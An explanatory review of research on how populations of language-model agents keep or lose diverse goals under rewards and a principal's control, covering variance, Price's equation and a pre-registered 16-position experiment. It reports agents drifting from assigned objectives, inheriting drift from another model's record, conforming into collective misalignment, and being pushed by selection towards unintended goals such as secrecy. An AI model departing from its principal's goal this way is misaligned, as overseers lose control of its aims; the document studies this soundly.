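# How populations of language model agents keep or lose diverse goals under incentives

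## Agents, goals, dispersion and incentives

A language model is a program that continues text, drawing each piece at random from a list of likely continuations. An agent is a running instance of a model that reads a situation, makes a choice and sees some of what other agents chose. A population is a group of agents that act repeatedly and react to one another. Researchers have built populations of ten agents trying to agree on a meaningless word, and of fifty agents chatting on a private social network. Populations also exist outside the laboratory. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) point to large online platforms where only agents post.

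When the environment rewards some choices more than others, the agents' goals may stay diverse or converge. If the rewards change, the population's goals may shift gradually, or stay the same for a while and then change suddenly. Distinguishing these cases requires a definition of a goal and a measure of how widely goals vary across agents.

### Why copies of one model differ

Most populations run on one model or a few. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so it is not obvious why they should disagree. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026), a framework for studying groups of small frozen models, names sampling, context and history as the causes. Sampling picks outputs at random, so two copies can answer the same text differently. Context is what each copy reads, such as a persona (a short description of the character it should play) or a message that only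 it received. History is each copy's memory, which fills up with different events over time. Without random sampling, copies given identical inputs all respond the same way, so a population of any size acts as a single agent.

Even with the randomness on, the copies share whatever errors training left in them. Ferreira uses a formula from survey statistics to show how much this reduces the value of combining their votes. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, then N copies voting on a question are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Twenty copies with ρ = 0.3 are worth about three. This number doesn't carry over to goals, which aren't votes, but some of the agreement in a population of copies was likewise there before the agents interacted.

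Alisch and colleagues tested how much persona and memory affect an agent's personality scores by giving one saved agent's persona, or its accumulated memory, to another. Across twenty pairs, either swap moved the recipient's scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. All twenty pairs shared one donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, so a milder donor might give a different figure. The tests also measured personality, which is not the same as goals.

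### How one agent's output becomes another's input

Agents in these experiments influence each other through text. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten agents repeatedly pick one of ten meaningless labels, with a reward for matching a partner. After each round, the software added to each agent's prompt a record of its own label, its partner's label, and whether the two matched. Without those records, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. With three or ten past records in the prompt, all five models reached full agreement at some point in every run, although some lost it again.

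In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), the agents had no memory, and each instead saw the current opinions of all the others.

Text can also carry behaviour from one model to a quite different one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated fund while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did not. The researchers then had the newer models continue from GPT-4o-mini's trading record. Several that had kept to the profit goal on their own, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, now drifted from it, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did not.

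### Three things a study may call a goal

A goal is what an agent pursues, and nobody observes that directly. What researchers record instead is one of the following.

An assigned objective is an instruction written into the agent's prompt, such as "maximise profit" in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues scored departures from this objective by how the budget was invested. The score was 0 if the whole budget was in stocks that served the assigned objective and 1 if it was all in stocks that served the rival objective.

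A stated opinion or value is what an agent says when asked. De Marzo and colleagues asked fifty copies of a model which of two positions they supported, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels, and did not reward either answer.

A choice made for pay is the option an agent picks after reading what each option earns, as in the 16-position experiment in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026).

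Most population experiments observe stated opinions or paid choices, which can sometimes stand in for assigned objectives. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) asked each agent to state its goal at the end of an earlier version of the trading simulation, and the answers closely tracked how far its trades had strayed. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, however, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,200 personas with value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and farm water limits. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, and only 2–7% changed later, over repeated conversations. So a population can lack the diversity its designers intended even before its agents interact.

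How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions and once from decisions in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also avoid picking a side in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

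Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat choices as the better evidence. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. This avoids the question of whether a model wants anything, but it doesn't settle what a paid choice reveals. Twenty agents who all take the best-paid option may have shared the goal of earning the most all along and differed at the start only in how they pursued it. For paid choices, "the goals converged" means that the options the agents pursue converged.

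Agents that make the same choice can also differ in their underlying preferences. Saab and Abdallah could see the probability their models gave to each label, as well as the label that came out. In TinyLlama populations with three past records, every agent ended up producing the same label in eight of nine runs, but the underlying preferences formed one connected group in only two of the nine.

### Measuring dispersion

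Goal dispersion, V, is the variance of goals across the agents of one population at one time. Give each agent's goal a position k on a scale, take the average position k̄, and average the squared distances from it:

V = (1/N) Σ (kᵢ − k̄)²

Four agents at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12 have an average position of 6. Their squared distances from it are 36, 4, 4 and 36, so V = 80/4 = 20. If all four move to 12, V falls to 0. A collapse is a fall in V to near zero within a run, whichever goal the agents end on. A collapse can be what the owner of the agents wanted, as it would be here if the intended goal was 12.

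V measures how far apart agents are, not how many different goals they have. Suppose the agents at 4 and 8 join the one at 12, while the one at 0 stays put. The number of different goals falls from four to two, but V rises from 20 to 27. V drops to zero only when the last agent also moves to 12.

To judge whether a value of V is large, one needs a reference point, and the usual one is an even scatter. Number K positions from 0 to K − 1 and put equally many agents on each. The average position is (K − 1)/2 and the average squared position is (K − 1)(2K − 1)/6. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

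V = (K − 1)(2K − 1)/6 − (K − 1)²/4 = (K² − 1)/12

Agents spread evenly over 16 positions have V = (16² − 1)/12 = 255/12 = 21.25. Twenty agents choosing positions at random would have a slightly lower V on average, about 20.2, because V is measured from the group's own average, which is usually closer to its members than the midpoint of the scale is. Two equal groups at opposite ends, 0 and 15, would give V = 56.25.

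V also depends on the scale. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of how physicists model changing opinions, note that a yes-or-no opinion may be coded as +1 and −1 or as 1 and 0. An even split gives V = 1 with the first coding and V = 0.25 with the second, so V is comparable between experiments only when they use the same scale.

### Dispersion within a run and across runs

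Researchers usually repeat an experiment under the same condition with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random set-up of each run. In a simplified version of a result from Qian's experiment, every agent ends at position 12 in seven of eight runs and at 0 in the remaining run. V is zero in each run, so none of these populations is diverse.

The mean position over the eight runs is (7 × 12 + 0)/8 = 10.5, which no agent holds in any run. The variance of the eight run averages is (7 × 1.5² + 10.5²)/8 = 15.75, about three quarters of the even-scatter value. Pooling the agents from all eight runs and computing a single variance also gives 15.75, which could be mistaken for a healthy spread of goals even though V is 0 in every run. Conversely, if the agents spread evenly over all 16 positions in every run, V is 21.25 each time, but the run averages are all 7.5.

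Groups under identical conditions can end up in different states because of drift, which is change in a population caused by random sampling alone, with no option favoured. (Menon uses "goal drift" differently, to mean a departure from an assigned objective.) In Ferreira's account, one agent's arbitrary pick is evidence for the next agent, whose pick is evidence for another, until the whole group agrees on something none of them preferred.

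A single run can't show any of this, and a few runs may not either. If one run in eight goes the other way, three runs will all end at 12 about two-thirds of the time. Alisch and colleagues argue for repeated runs in general. They ran their fifty-agent world ten times from the same start and found 32 of 37 measures of its social life stable. They could distinguish the tendency of the same pairs of agents to keep forming lasting ties from chance with ten runs, but not with five.

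### Incentives and the shape of a response

In *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), Qian describes two competing influences on a population's average goal. The environment rewards some goals more than others, while a principal (the person or organisation the agents work for) pulls the agents towards the intended goal. The residual is the distance that remains between the average goal and the intended one. A population can have zero dispersion and a large residual if all its agents share the same wrong goal. The models of this process use the following quantities besides V.

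| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| g | incentive strength | how much more the environment pays for each step away from the intended goal |
| γ | control strength | how strongly a principal pulls or pays agents towards the intended goal |
| λ | choice precision | how reliably an agent picks the better-paid option; zero means random choice |
| β | conformity strength | how steeply an agent's choice follows the visible majority |
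| h | bias | an agent's lean towards one option, from training or from pay, on the scale of the majority's pull |

Many of these models are mean-field models, in which each agent responds to the population's aggregate state rather than to particular partners. That state can be a single number, such as the share of agents that favour option A. Each agent chooses in response to this number, and the agents' choices then update it. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to simulate people. A running signal about the population guides each simulated person, whose decisions then update the signal. The simulator matched real records of human decisions more closely than simulators without the signal.

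The simplification of using one average fits De Marzo's agents well, since each one sees everybody's opinion, but it fits badly where agents meet only their own kind, because one average can't represent separate groups that never talk to each other. When Saab and Abdallah paired agents of four different models by similarity, 21 of 189 runs ended in agreement, compared with 78 of 189 when they kept the number of conversations the same but chose participants and partners at random.

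A population's average can respond smoothly to a change in incentives, meaning that a small change in incentives shifts the average by a proportionally small amount. A plastic ruler held upright by its ends, without squeezing, behaves this way when a finger presses sideways on its middle. A light push bends it a little, and a harder push bends it more.

A ruler squeezed from both ends may bow to the left. If nudged, it springs back, so the bowed shape is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances. The attractor's basin is the set of starting positions from which the ruler settles to the left. The same squeeze could also bow the ruler to the right. Having two attractors under identical conditions is called bistability, and the starting position or a slight hand movement determines which one the ruler reaches. A left-bowed ruler pushed to the right barely moves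 at first, then snaps across, which is a threshold response. It stays on the right when the push ends, and returning it to the left takes a push from the other side. This difference between the way there and the way back is called hysteresis.

An incentive acts on a population like a finger pushing a bent ruler, and whatever makes agents follow one another acts like the squeeze that bends it. De Marzo and colleagues, who also mention the bent ruler, point out that a population can show hysteresis even if no single agent has memory. Two groups with the same members and the same outside influence can hold opposite opinions because of their different histories.

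People usually set pay or oversight by making a small change, looking at the effect and adjusting. That works if agents respond smoothly. Suppose instead that agents adopt the intended goal only once γ rises above 8, and abandon it only when γ falls below 5. A principal who raises γ from 6 to 7 before the agents have adopted the goal sees no effect, and may well decide that oversight is useless when a slightly larger increase would have worked. A principal who has already passed 8 can lower γ to 6 and keep the result. If that principal then cuts γ to 4, all the agents abandon the goal, and returning to 6 doesn't bring it back. A pilot run with γ between 5 and 8 therefore shows little except whether the population had already adopted the goal when the pilot began.

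Qian gives a similar warning based on the 16-position experiment. The intuition that "a bit more oversight buys a bit more alignment" depends on agents having a spread of goals for the extra oversight to act on, and his populations had almost no spread. Each had at most twenty agents, all running on one company's model.

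## Selection against control: the model that predicts a smooth response

In his theory paper, Qian derives a formula for the residual. Under this formula, small changes in pay or control have small effects. His later experiment couldn't test the formula because goal dispersion collapsed in all 72 runs. The derivation shows why the formula needs dispersion and what would have to sustain that dispersion.

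Qian starts from the premise that agents can learn beliefs because the world has a correct answer for them to approach, but that there is no correct goal to learn. A population's goals therefore change only through the principal's pull, which Qian calls control, or the environment's rewards, which he calls selection.

### Control moves goals, selection moves resources

Put every goal on a line. Agent a has the goal kₐ, and the intended goal is k\*. Control pulls each agent towards k\* at a speed proportional to its distance:

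dkₐ/dt = −γ(kₐ − k\*)

With γ = 0.5 and nothing else acting, an agent covers about 39% of its remaining distance in each unit of time.

Selection works on resources instead. Each agent holds a share wₐ of something the population needs in order to act, such as compute or budget, and agents that do well earn more of it. A company might, for instance, give more work to the agents that brought in the most revenue last month. If agent a's resources grow at the rate Gₐ, and the population's total grows at the rate Ḡ, then the agent's share changes according to the replicator equation:

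dwₐ/dt = wₐ(Gₐ − Ḡ)

An agent with 10% of the resources that grows at 5% while the total grows at 3% gains 0.2 percentage points of share. Biologists use the same equation for competing types of organism, with reproduction in place of earnings. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) derives it from the definition of a share, by dividing each type's growing population by the growing total.

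The average goal in this model, k̄ = Σ wₐkₐ, and V both weight each agent by its share of the resources. The average can therefore move even if no agent changes its goal. Two agents at positions 0 and 12 with equal resources have an average of 6 and a V of 36. If the second agent comes to hold three quarters of the resources, the average rises to 9 and V falls to 27.

### Price's equation and the residual

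Qian uses a result from evolutionary biology to find how fast selection moves the average. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, showed that selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to reproduce more.

Price's equation doesn't require genes. Price gave the example of a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. The covariance between IQ and passing gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start the course and those who complete it. If the course also changes students' IQs, a second term has to account for that. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the full equation for a trait z and success w as

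w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where a bar or an E denotes an average and Δ a change. In Qian's model the covariance term is selection, and the other term is control, which changes the agents' goals directly.

The equation can be checked on four agents with equal resources at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12, for which V = 20. Suppose that in one round their resources grow by factors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Their shares become about 21.7%, 23.9%, 26.1% and 28.3%, and the average goal rises from 6 to 6.43. Price's equation gives the same change with less arithmetic. The covariance between position and growth factor equals the slope times the variance of position. The growth factor rises by 0.025 per unit of position, so the covariance is 0.025 × 20 = 0.5. Dividing by the average growth factor of 1.15 gives a change of 0.43.

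In continuous time, growth rates replace the factors and the division drops out. Qian assumes that the growth rate rises by the same amount g for each step along the line:

Gₐ = Ḡ + g(kₐ − k̄)

The covariance between growth rate and goal is then Vg. Adding the pull of control gives the motion of the average:

dk̄/dt = Vg − γ(k̄ − k\*)

The average stops moving when the two terms cancel, which happens at

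k̄ − k\* = Vg/γ

With V = 4, g = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, selection pushes the average away from the target at 1.2 positions per unit of time, and control balances that push once the average is 2.4 positions from the target. If V stays fixed, doubling g doubles this distance and doubling γ halves it.

When goals differ in more than one respect, selection can also shift the average preference for something that isn't rewarded. Suppose agents vary in how much they favour speed and secrecy. Each preference has a variance of 4, the two have a covariance of 2, and only speed is rewarded, at 0.3 per step. Selection pushes the average towards speed at 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and towards secrecy at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because the agents that gain resources for being fast also tend to be secretive. With γ = 0.5, the population settles 2.4 steps from the target in speed and 1.2 in secrecy. Pathiraja and Wacker describe a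 related pattern in evolution, the "flying kite effect", in which a population approaches the best combination of traits along a curve because its traits vary together.

### When the population settles at all

The formula gives a resting point, but the population returns there after a disturbance only if control is strong enough. If reward rises more steeply the further the average moves from the target, a disturbance away from the resting point strengthens both the pull back and the push outwards. When Vg grows by s for each unit the average moves, the population returns only if γ > s. When goals differ in several respects, Qian replaces s with the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix of these slopes. Even if this condition holds, the population may drift further away for a while before it returns.

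With V = 4 and a pay gradient that starts at 0.3 and grows by 0.2 with each step from the target, s = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The population settles 1 step from the target at γ = 2, 6 steps away at γ = 1, and 12 steps away at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8 it has no resting point, and the average keeps moving until it reaches the end of the scale or the pay changes. The smooth formula therefore has a threshold whenever the pay gradient grows with distance from the target.

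Qian's theory assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resource is worth less than the one before. It excludes all-or-nothing goals and goals that an agent can fully satisfy. One might expect sudden changes with those goals, so the predicted response is smooth partly because the theory leaves them out.

### The case for changing what pays

In the formula, the residual is zero if g = 0, if V = 0 or if γ is infinite. In the first case the environment gives no extra reward for leaving the target, and in the second selection has no differences to act on. With several dimensions, the residual is also zero if the agents differ only in ways that don't affect their reward.

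When V = 0, the outcome depends on how control works. In the model, control moves every agent towards the target regardless of what else the agent could earn, so a population with identical goals reaches it. If the principal instead offers a bonus for choosing the target, as in Qian's experiment, all the agents may prefer a larger reward elsewhere. Their dispersion is then zero, but their residual is large.

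Qian draws a policy conclusion from the formula: "Spend first on g." Matching the incentives to what the principal wants removes the residual for any γ and any V. Stronger oversight only opposes the underlying drift, which continues. He adds that reducing g preserves the population's diversity, which he values because agents with different perceptions can know more together than any of them alone.

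The formula gives no reason to prefer reducing g over raising γ, since halving g has the same effect as doubling γ. Choosing between them requires knowing how hard each change is to make, which Qian's paper doesn't estimate. He is right that g can reach zero while γ can't reach infinity. But a principal who wants g = 0 must find every difference between the agents that the environment rewards. In the example above, a principal who forgot about speed would also get a more secretive population.

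The argument about diversity is weaker because Qian's limit on what a group can achieve depends on what its agents perceive, whereas V measures how far apart their goals are. In his tests of that limit, four models tried to choose the correct action for the same 100 items, with accuracy from 79% to 96%. Pairing models that made different mistakes added up to about 0.2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while running the same model twice added none. The models all had the same task, so a population could lose all its goal dispersion and still keep the kind of diversity that was useful in these tests.

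Qian concedes that the mathematics is textbook control theory and claims only its application to agents as new. A motor that follows a steadily moving target trails it by a distance equal to the target's speed divided by the strength of the correction. The residual is the same ratio, with the drift Vg as the speed and γ as the strength of the correction. Similarly, Pathiraja and Wacker find that their equations for a population under selection and mutation have the same form as the Kalman–Bucy filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

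### What happens to V

Qian treats V as "quasi-static", holding it fixed while the average moves. Price's equation can't justify this because, as Frank points out, its general form lacks the information needed to follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. Predicting the next change in the average requires the next covariance, and *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that this covariance depends on finer details of the distribution, such as its skew.

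Qian's paper gives no equation for V, but one follows from his model if we add two assumptions. The first is that the goals form a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The second is that each agent's goal also receives fresh random nudges, independent across agents, that add variance σ² per unit of time. We keep the assumption that pay rises in a straight line. Three processes can then change V.

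Control shrinks every agent's distance from the average at the rate γ. V is an average of squared distances, so it shrinks at twice that rate, which contributes −2γV to V's rate of change.

The random nudges contribute +σ².

Applying Price's equation to the squared distance (k − k̄)², instead of to k, gives the effect of selection on the spread. The change in the average squared distance is the covariance between growth rate and squared distance, which equals g times the average of (k − k̄)³. In a bell curve, the cubed distances above and below the average cancel, so this covariance is zero and selection moves the curve without making it narrower or wider.

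Together these give

dV/dt = −2γV + σ²

Results from biology agree with each part. *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?* (De Gioia, 2026) models microbes competing for a nutrient. When growth increased linearly with the trait, selection changed the trait's variance only through skew, while mutation added to it at a constant rate. Pathiraja and Wacker's more general equations reduce to the one above if control is the only pull and pay has no curvature. Pathiraja and Wacker also prove that a population that starts normally distributed stays that way.

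V stops changing at σ²/(2γ). Putting that value into Qian's formula gives a residual of

σ²g/(2γ²)

The table uses σ² = 4 and g = 0.3.

| γ | V at rest | Residual if V stayed at 4 | Residual with V free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Doubling control (γ) from 0.5 to 1 cuts the residual to a quarter, whereas Qian's formula with a fixed V predicts a half. Stronger control pulls the average back harder and also halves the dispersion that selection acts on. For the same reason, reducing oversight raises the residual more than the fixed-V formula predicts. Halving γ from 0.5 to 0.25 quadruples it, from 2.4 to 9.6.

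The response is still smooth, but the relative effects of g and γ change. A 10% cut in g reduces the residual by 10%, while a 10% increase in γ reduces it by about 17%. This favours oversight more than Qian's "Spend first on g" does, although the extra reduction comes with a loss of goal diversity.

The difference also matters for testing the formula. Qian decided in advance to accept a residual that varied as γ raised to a power between −1.4 and −0.6. If constant noise had maintained his agents' dispersion, and his bonus had acted like the model's γ, the power would have been −2 and the formula would have failed the test.

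V approaches its resting value at the rate 2γ, twice the rate at which the average moves. In evolution under stabilising selection, which favours a middling value of a trait, the average instead reaches its best value quickly and the variance takes much longer to settle, according to *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection*. Treating the variance as fixed for a while makes sense in that case, but less so for agents whose principal adjusts each goal directly.

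Without noise, V decays. If a population starts at the target with V = 4, g = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and σ² = 0, its average drifts 0.6 positions away over about 1.4 units of time, then returns to the target as the differences between agents disappear. The fixed-V formula would put it 2.4 positions away permanently.

Biologists have long studied a similar problem, why living populations still vary. *Maintenance of polygenic variation through a balance between mutation and stabilizing selection* notes that stabilising selection alone would eventually eliminate all variability in a trait that depends on a finite number of genes. The simplest remedy is mutation, which keeps supplying new variants. *The maintenance of genetic variability by mutation in a polygenic character* (Lande, 1976) gives a classic model of the balance between mutation and selection. In Qian's model, control removes variation the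 way stabilising selection does, and σ² plays the role of mutation.

### When selection also changes the spread

Selection leaves V unchanged only if the population follows a bell curve and reward is linear, and a small population soon stops fitting a bell curve. A bell curve always has someone further out to gain resources, but a population of twenty agents has a furthest member. For the earlier example of four agents at 0, 4, 8 and 12, with g = 0.3 and no control or noise, selection reduces V from 20 to about 7.7 after one unit of time. After five units, V is 0.04 because the agent at 12 holds more than 99% of the resources.

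Curved pay changes V even in a large population. If pay has a peak, agents on both sides of it lose resources to those near it. This adds the term −cV² to the equation, where c measures how sharply pay curves. With σ² = 4, γ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, V settles at 2 instead of 4.

If the reward rises faster and faster away from the target, selection widens the spread instead of narrowing it. In the earlier example, where the reward gradient grew by 0.2 with each step, a fixed V of 4 gave a minimum γ of 0.8. If V can change and σ² = 4, the minimum rises to about 0.89. Below that value, V and the average both keep growing until they reach the limits of the scale.

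### What could supply the noise

Sampling is the obvious source of noise in language model agents, but the formula applies only if V counts just the differences that agents carry forward. Suppose an agent's goal stays at 5 and chance makes it choose 7 in one round. It earns more, but it returns to 5 in the next round, so the second term of Price's equation cancels the gain from the first. The spread of observed choices would therefore include variation that selection can't act on.

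Memory can turn a chance choice into a lasting difference, since an agent that reads "I chose 7 and got a high reward" may choose 7 again. Imperfect copying could also create lasting differences, and it is closer to mutation. If an operator replaces weak agents with new ones that run on rewritten versions of the successful agents' prompts, each rewrite may shift the goal slightly.

The nudges must also differ between agents to add diversity. Copies of one model tend to err in the same direction, and agents that read the same messages receive the same nudge. If the nudges to any two agents have correlation ρ, then in a large population only the fraction 1 − ρ of σ² adds to V. The rest moves the whole population together. With σ² = 4, γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, V settles at 2.8 instead of 4. The remaining 1.2 appears as variance between the averages of separate runs, which makes the outcome less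 predictable without making any population more diverse.

The required noise is large. Even scatter across 16 positions gives V = 21.25. With γ = 0.5, keeping V at a quarter of that value requires σ² ≈ 5.3, which means random movements of about 2.3 positions per unit of time. With ρ = 0.3, the required movements rise to about 2.8 positions.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, might produce more variation. Qian couldn't try this because the provider rejected the setting, so his agents had only the model's default randomness. To sustain dispersion, he suggests paying agents to explore, which is related to paying them to differ from one another, or giving them different objectives. With different objectives, control would keep the agents' goals apart, but wherever resources depend on pay, the agents with the best-paid objectives would still accumulate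 most of the resources.

More noise helps only if the agents also keep responding to pay. In Qian's earlier attempts with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the agents scattered almost evenly across the 16-position scale, with V between about 18 and 21. That gave them the dispersion the formula needs, but they scattered in the same way whatever the pay and control were, so g had no effect on them.

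## A pre-registered test on a frontier model

Qian then tried a model that did respond to rewards. In an experiment published in July 2026, twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model from Anthropic, repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a scale while he varied the rewards for those positions. He pre-registered the test, meaning he publicly recorded his predictions, the pass marks and the rule for reaching a verdict before running it.

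### The pay rule

Each run lasted 18 rounds, and in every round each agent picked a position from 0 to 15. An agent's position counted as its goal, so V here measures the spread of choices. Pay had three parts:

- The environment paid g(12 − |k − 12|) at position k. This reward starts at zero, rises by g with each step to a peak of 12g at position 12, and falls to 9g at position 15.
- The principal paid a bonus γ at position 0, the intended goal, and no bonus anywhere else.
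- A coordination dividend, J = 1, rewarded agents for choosing the same position as others.

With g = 0.7 and γ = 6, an agent earns, before any dividend, 6 at position 0, 0.7 at position 1, 4.2 at position 6 and 8.4 at position 12.

Qian combined three values of γ (2, 6 and 18) with three values of g (0.25, 0.7 and 2). He ran each of the nine conditions with the same eight seeds, for 72 runs, and used another 32 runs to test small changes in γ and g. The agents made 37,440 choices in all, and the software could read every one. The whole project, including a companion experiment on markets, cost $138.76 in model fees.

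The main prediction was that the residual would grow in proportion to g and shrink in proportion to γ, within preset limits. The formula applies only when the agents are dispersed, so a condition counted only if V stayed at or above 5.31, a quarter of its value under even scatter, 21.25. The average position also had to be above 0 and no higher than 10, with at most 20% of the agents beyond the peak. If fewer than six of the nine conditions met these requirements, the verdict would be an abstention.

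### Results

None of the nine conditions counted. The highest V in any of the 72 runs was 4.85, and the median was zero. The table lists the conditions by the ratio of the peak reward to the bonus. Since the intended goal is position 0, the residual equals the average position.

| γ | g | Peak reward, 12g | 12g/γ | Average residual ± standard deviation across runs | Average V | Where the eight runs ended |
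|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 0 ± 0 | 0 | all on the target |
| 18 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 0 ± 0 | 0 | all on the target |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0 ± 0 | 0 | all on the target |
| 18 | 2 | 24.0 | 1.33 | 10.56 ± 4.39 | 1.41 | seven at or near the peak, one near the target |
| 6 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.40 | 10.59 ± 4.45 | 0.96 | seven at or near the peak, one near the target |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 10.22 ± 4.74 | 0.46 | six at or near the peak, one at 7, one near the target |
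| 6 | 2 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 11.92 ± 1.52 | 0.73 | all at or near the peak |
| 2 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 11.94 ± 1.51 | 0.56 | all at or near the peak |
| 2 | 2 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 12.04 ± 1.59 | 0.70 | all at or near the peak |

When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all twenty agents chose position 0 in every measured round of every run. When the peak reward was at least four times the bonus, every population gathered at or near position 12. When the peak reward was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the bonus, the outcome varied between runs. With γ = 6 and g = 0.7, for example, the eight populations ended with average positions of 9.96, 13.00, 13.00, 12.00, 14.55, 0.25, 9.95 and 12.00.

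Qian describes the response as a step function, with bistability near the boundary. A population near the target and one near the peak had faced identical incentives.

Even the largest values of V don't indicate much diversity, because a single outlying agent can produce values about that large. The run with V = 4.85 had an average position of 14.55. Nineteen agents at position 15 and one at position 5 would give an average of 14.5 and V = 4.75. The run with γ = 18 and g = 2 that ended near the target had an average position of 0.45 and V = 4.00, close to what nineteen agents at 0 and one at 9 would give.

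### Two earlier attempts and the verdict

Qian's two earlier attempts, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, had failed in different ways. The first used eight positions and a linear reward. The agents' response saturated while the reward was still low, which restricted g to 0.2 or less, and within that range random variation hid any effect of g. The signal-to-noise ratio was 2.63, below the minimum of 3 that he had set in advance.

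The second attempt used the same 16 positions and peaked reward as the later experiment, and varied g and γ eightfold each. The agents spread almost evenly across the positions in all nine conditions. The fitted exponents of g and γ were 0.05 and −0.05, where the formula predicts 1 and −1, so neither had a visible effect.

Before paying for the large experiment, Qian therefore ran an $8.76 preliminary test to check that Claude Opus 4.8 responded to the game at all. The model did respond, and its populations then collapsed.

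Qian's verdict on the formula was "domain not found", and he regards it as neither confirmed nor falsified. He now describes it in the theory paper as "retired to its mathematical scope", which means that the formula still follows from its assumptions, but no population he has tested satisfies them.

The residuals were far larger than the formula predicts, which could be taken to refute it. With γ = 2 and g = 2, the average V of 0.70 gives a predicted residual of 0.70 × 2/2 = 0.70, but the actual residual was 12.04. With γ = 2 and g = 0.25, the prediction is about 0.06 and the result was 10.22. Qian answers that these populations lie outside the range in which the formula is supposed to hold. He set the minimum V before seeing the data, so he didn't invent that restriction to rescue a failed prediction, but it does mean that the formula makes no prediction about the populations he observed.

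Qian concludes more broadly that the required range appears to be empty at every capability level tested, but he tested only two, a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a frontier model. The preliminary test may also have made an intermediate case harder to find. Some of its pass marks depended on how strongly the agents concentrated, and Qian notes that extra sampling noise made those marks harder to reach. A model therefore had to concentrate enough to enter the experiment, which then excluded populations that concentrated too much. A model with less reliable choices might have met both requirements, or neither.

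Qian says the study is limited by its use of one model family from one vendor, and he calls its populations toy-sized. He considers replication on another company's model the main open task.

### A lone agent would switch at the same point

Qian concludes that populations of frontier agents are "discrete attractor systems". His pay rule and run-by-run results support only part of that conclusion.

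An agent that wants the highest pay and never sees another agent would choose position 12 if 12g is larger than γ, and position 0 if γ is larger. Twenty isolated copies would all make the same choice, so their V would be zero, and a small change in pay past γ = 12g would move them all at once. The two main findings, collapse and a step, could therefore appear without any influence between agents.

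The grid can't separate individual choice from influence because every condition in it involves interaction. A condition without interaction would keep the reward and the bonus, remove the coordination dividend, and hide what the other agents chose. If isolated agents also switched together, the step would come from how each agent interprets its incentives.

A second method is to disturb some agents and see whether the rest follow. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) changes a neighbour's stated opinion and measures how far an agent moves towards it, to distinguish real influence from agreement that arises because the agents run on the same model. In Qian's game, a researcher could place five agents at position 3 and count how many others joined them.

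His results do contain some evidence of influence, in the positions that populations chose near the peak. With γ = 2 and g = 2, the reward was 24 at position 12 and 2 at the target, so an isolated agent could easily choose 12. But only three of the eight populations settled there. The others gathered at about 10, 13 or 15, where the reward was 20, 22 or 18. Isolated agents that misread the rewards might scatter across those positions, but they would have no reason to cluster tightly around a different position in each run.

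Qian attributes these groups to the coordination dividend, which he had said in advance could make results imprecise by one to three positions. An agent in a crowd at 13 gains g by moving alone to 12 but loses the dividend, so it may earn more by staying. Whether this explains the crowds depends on how the dividend is calculated. If matching the whole group pays at most 1, the dividend explains a crowd at 13 when g = 0.25 or 0.7, but not when g = 2, because an agent that leaves gains 2 and loses at most 1. The agents in the crowds that formed at g = 2 would then have followed one another more closely than their pay justified. If the dividend instead grows with the number of matching agents, pay alone could hold a large crowd together almost anywhere.

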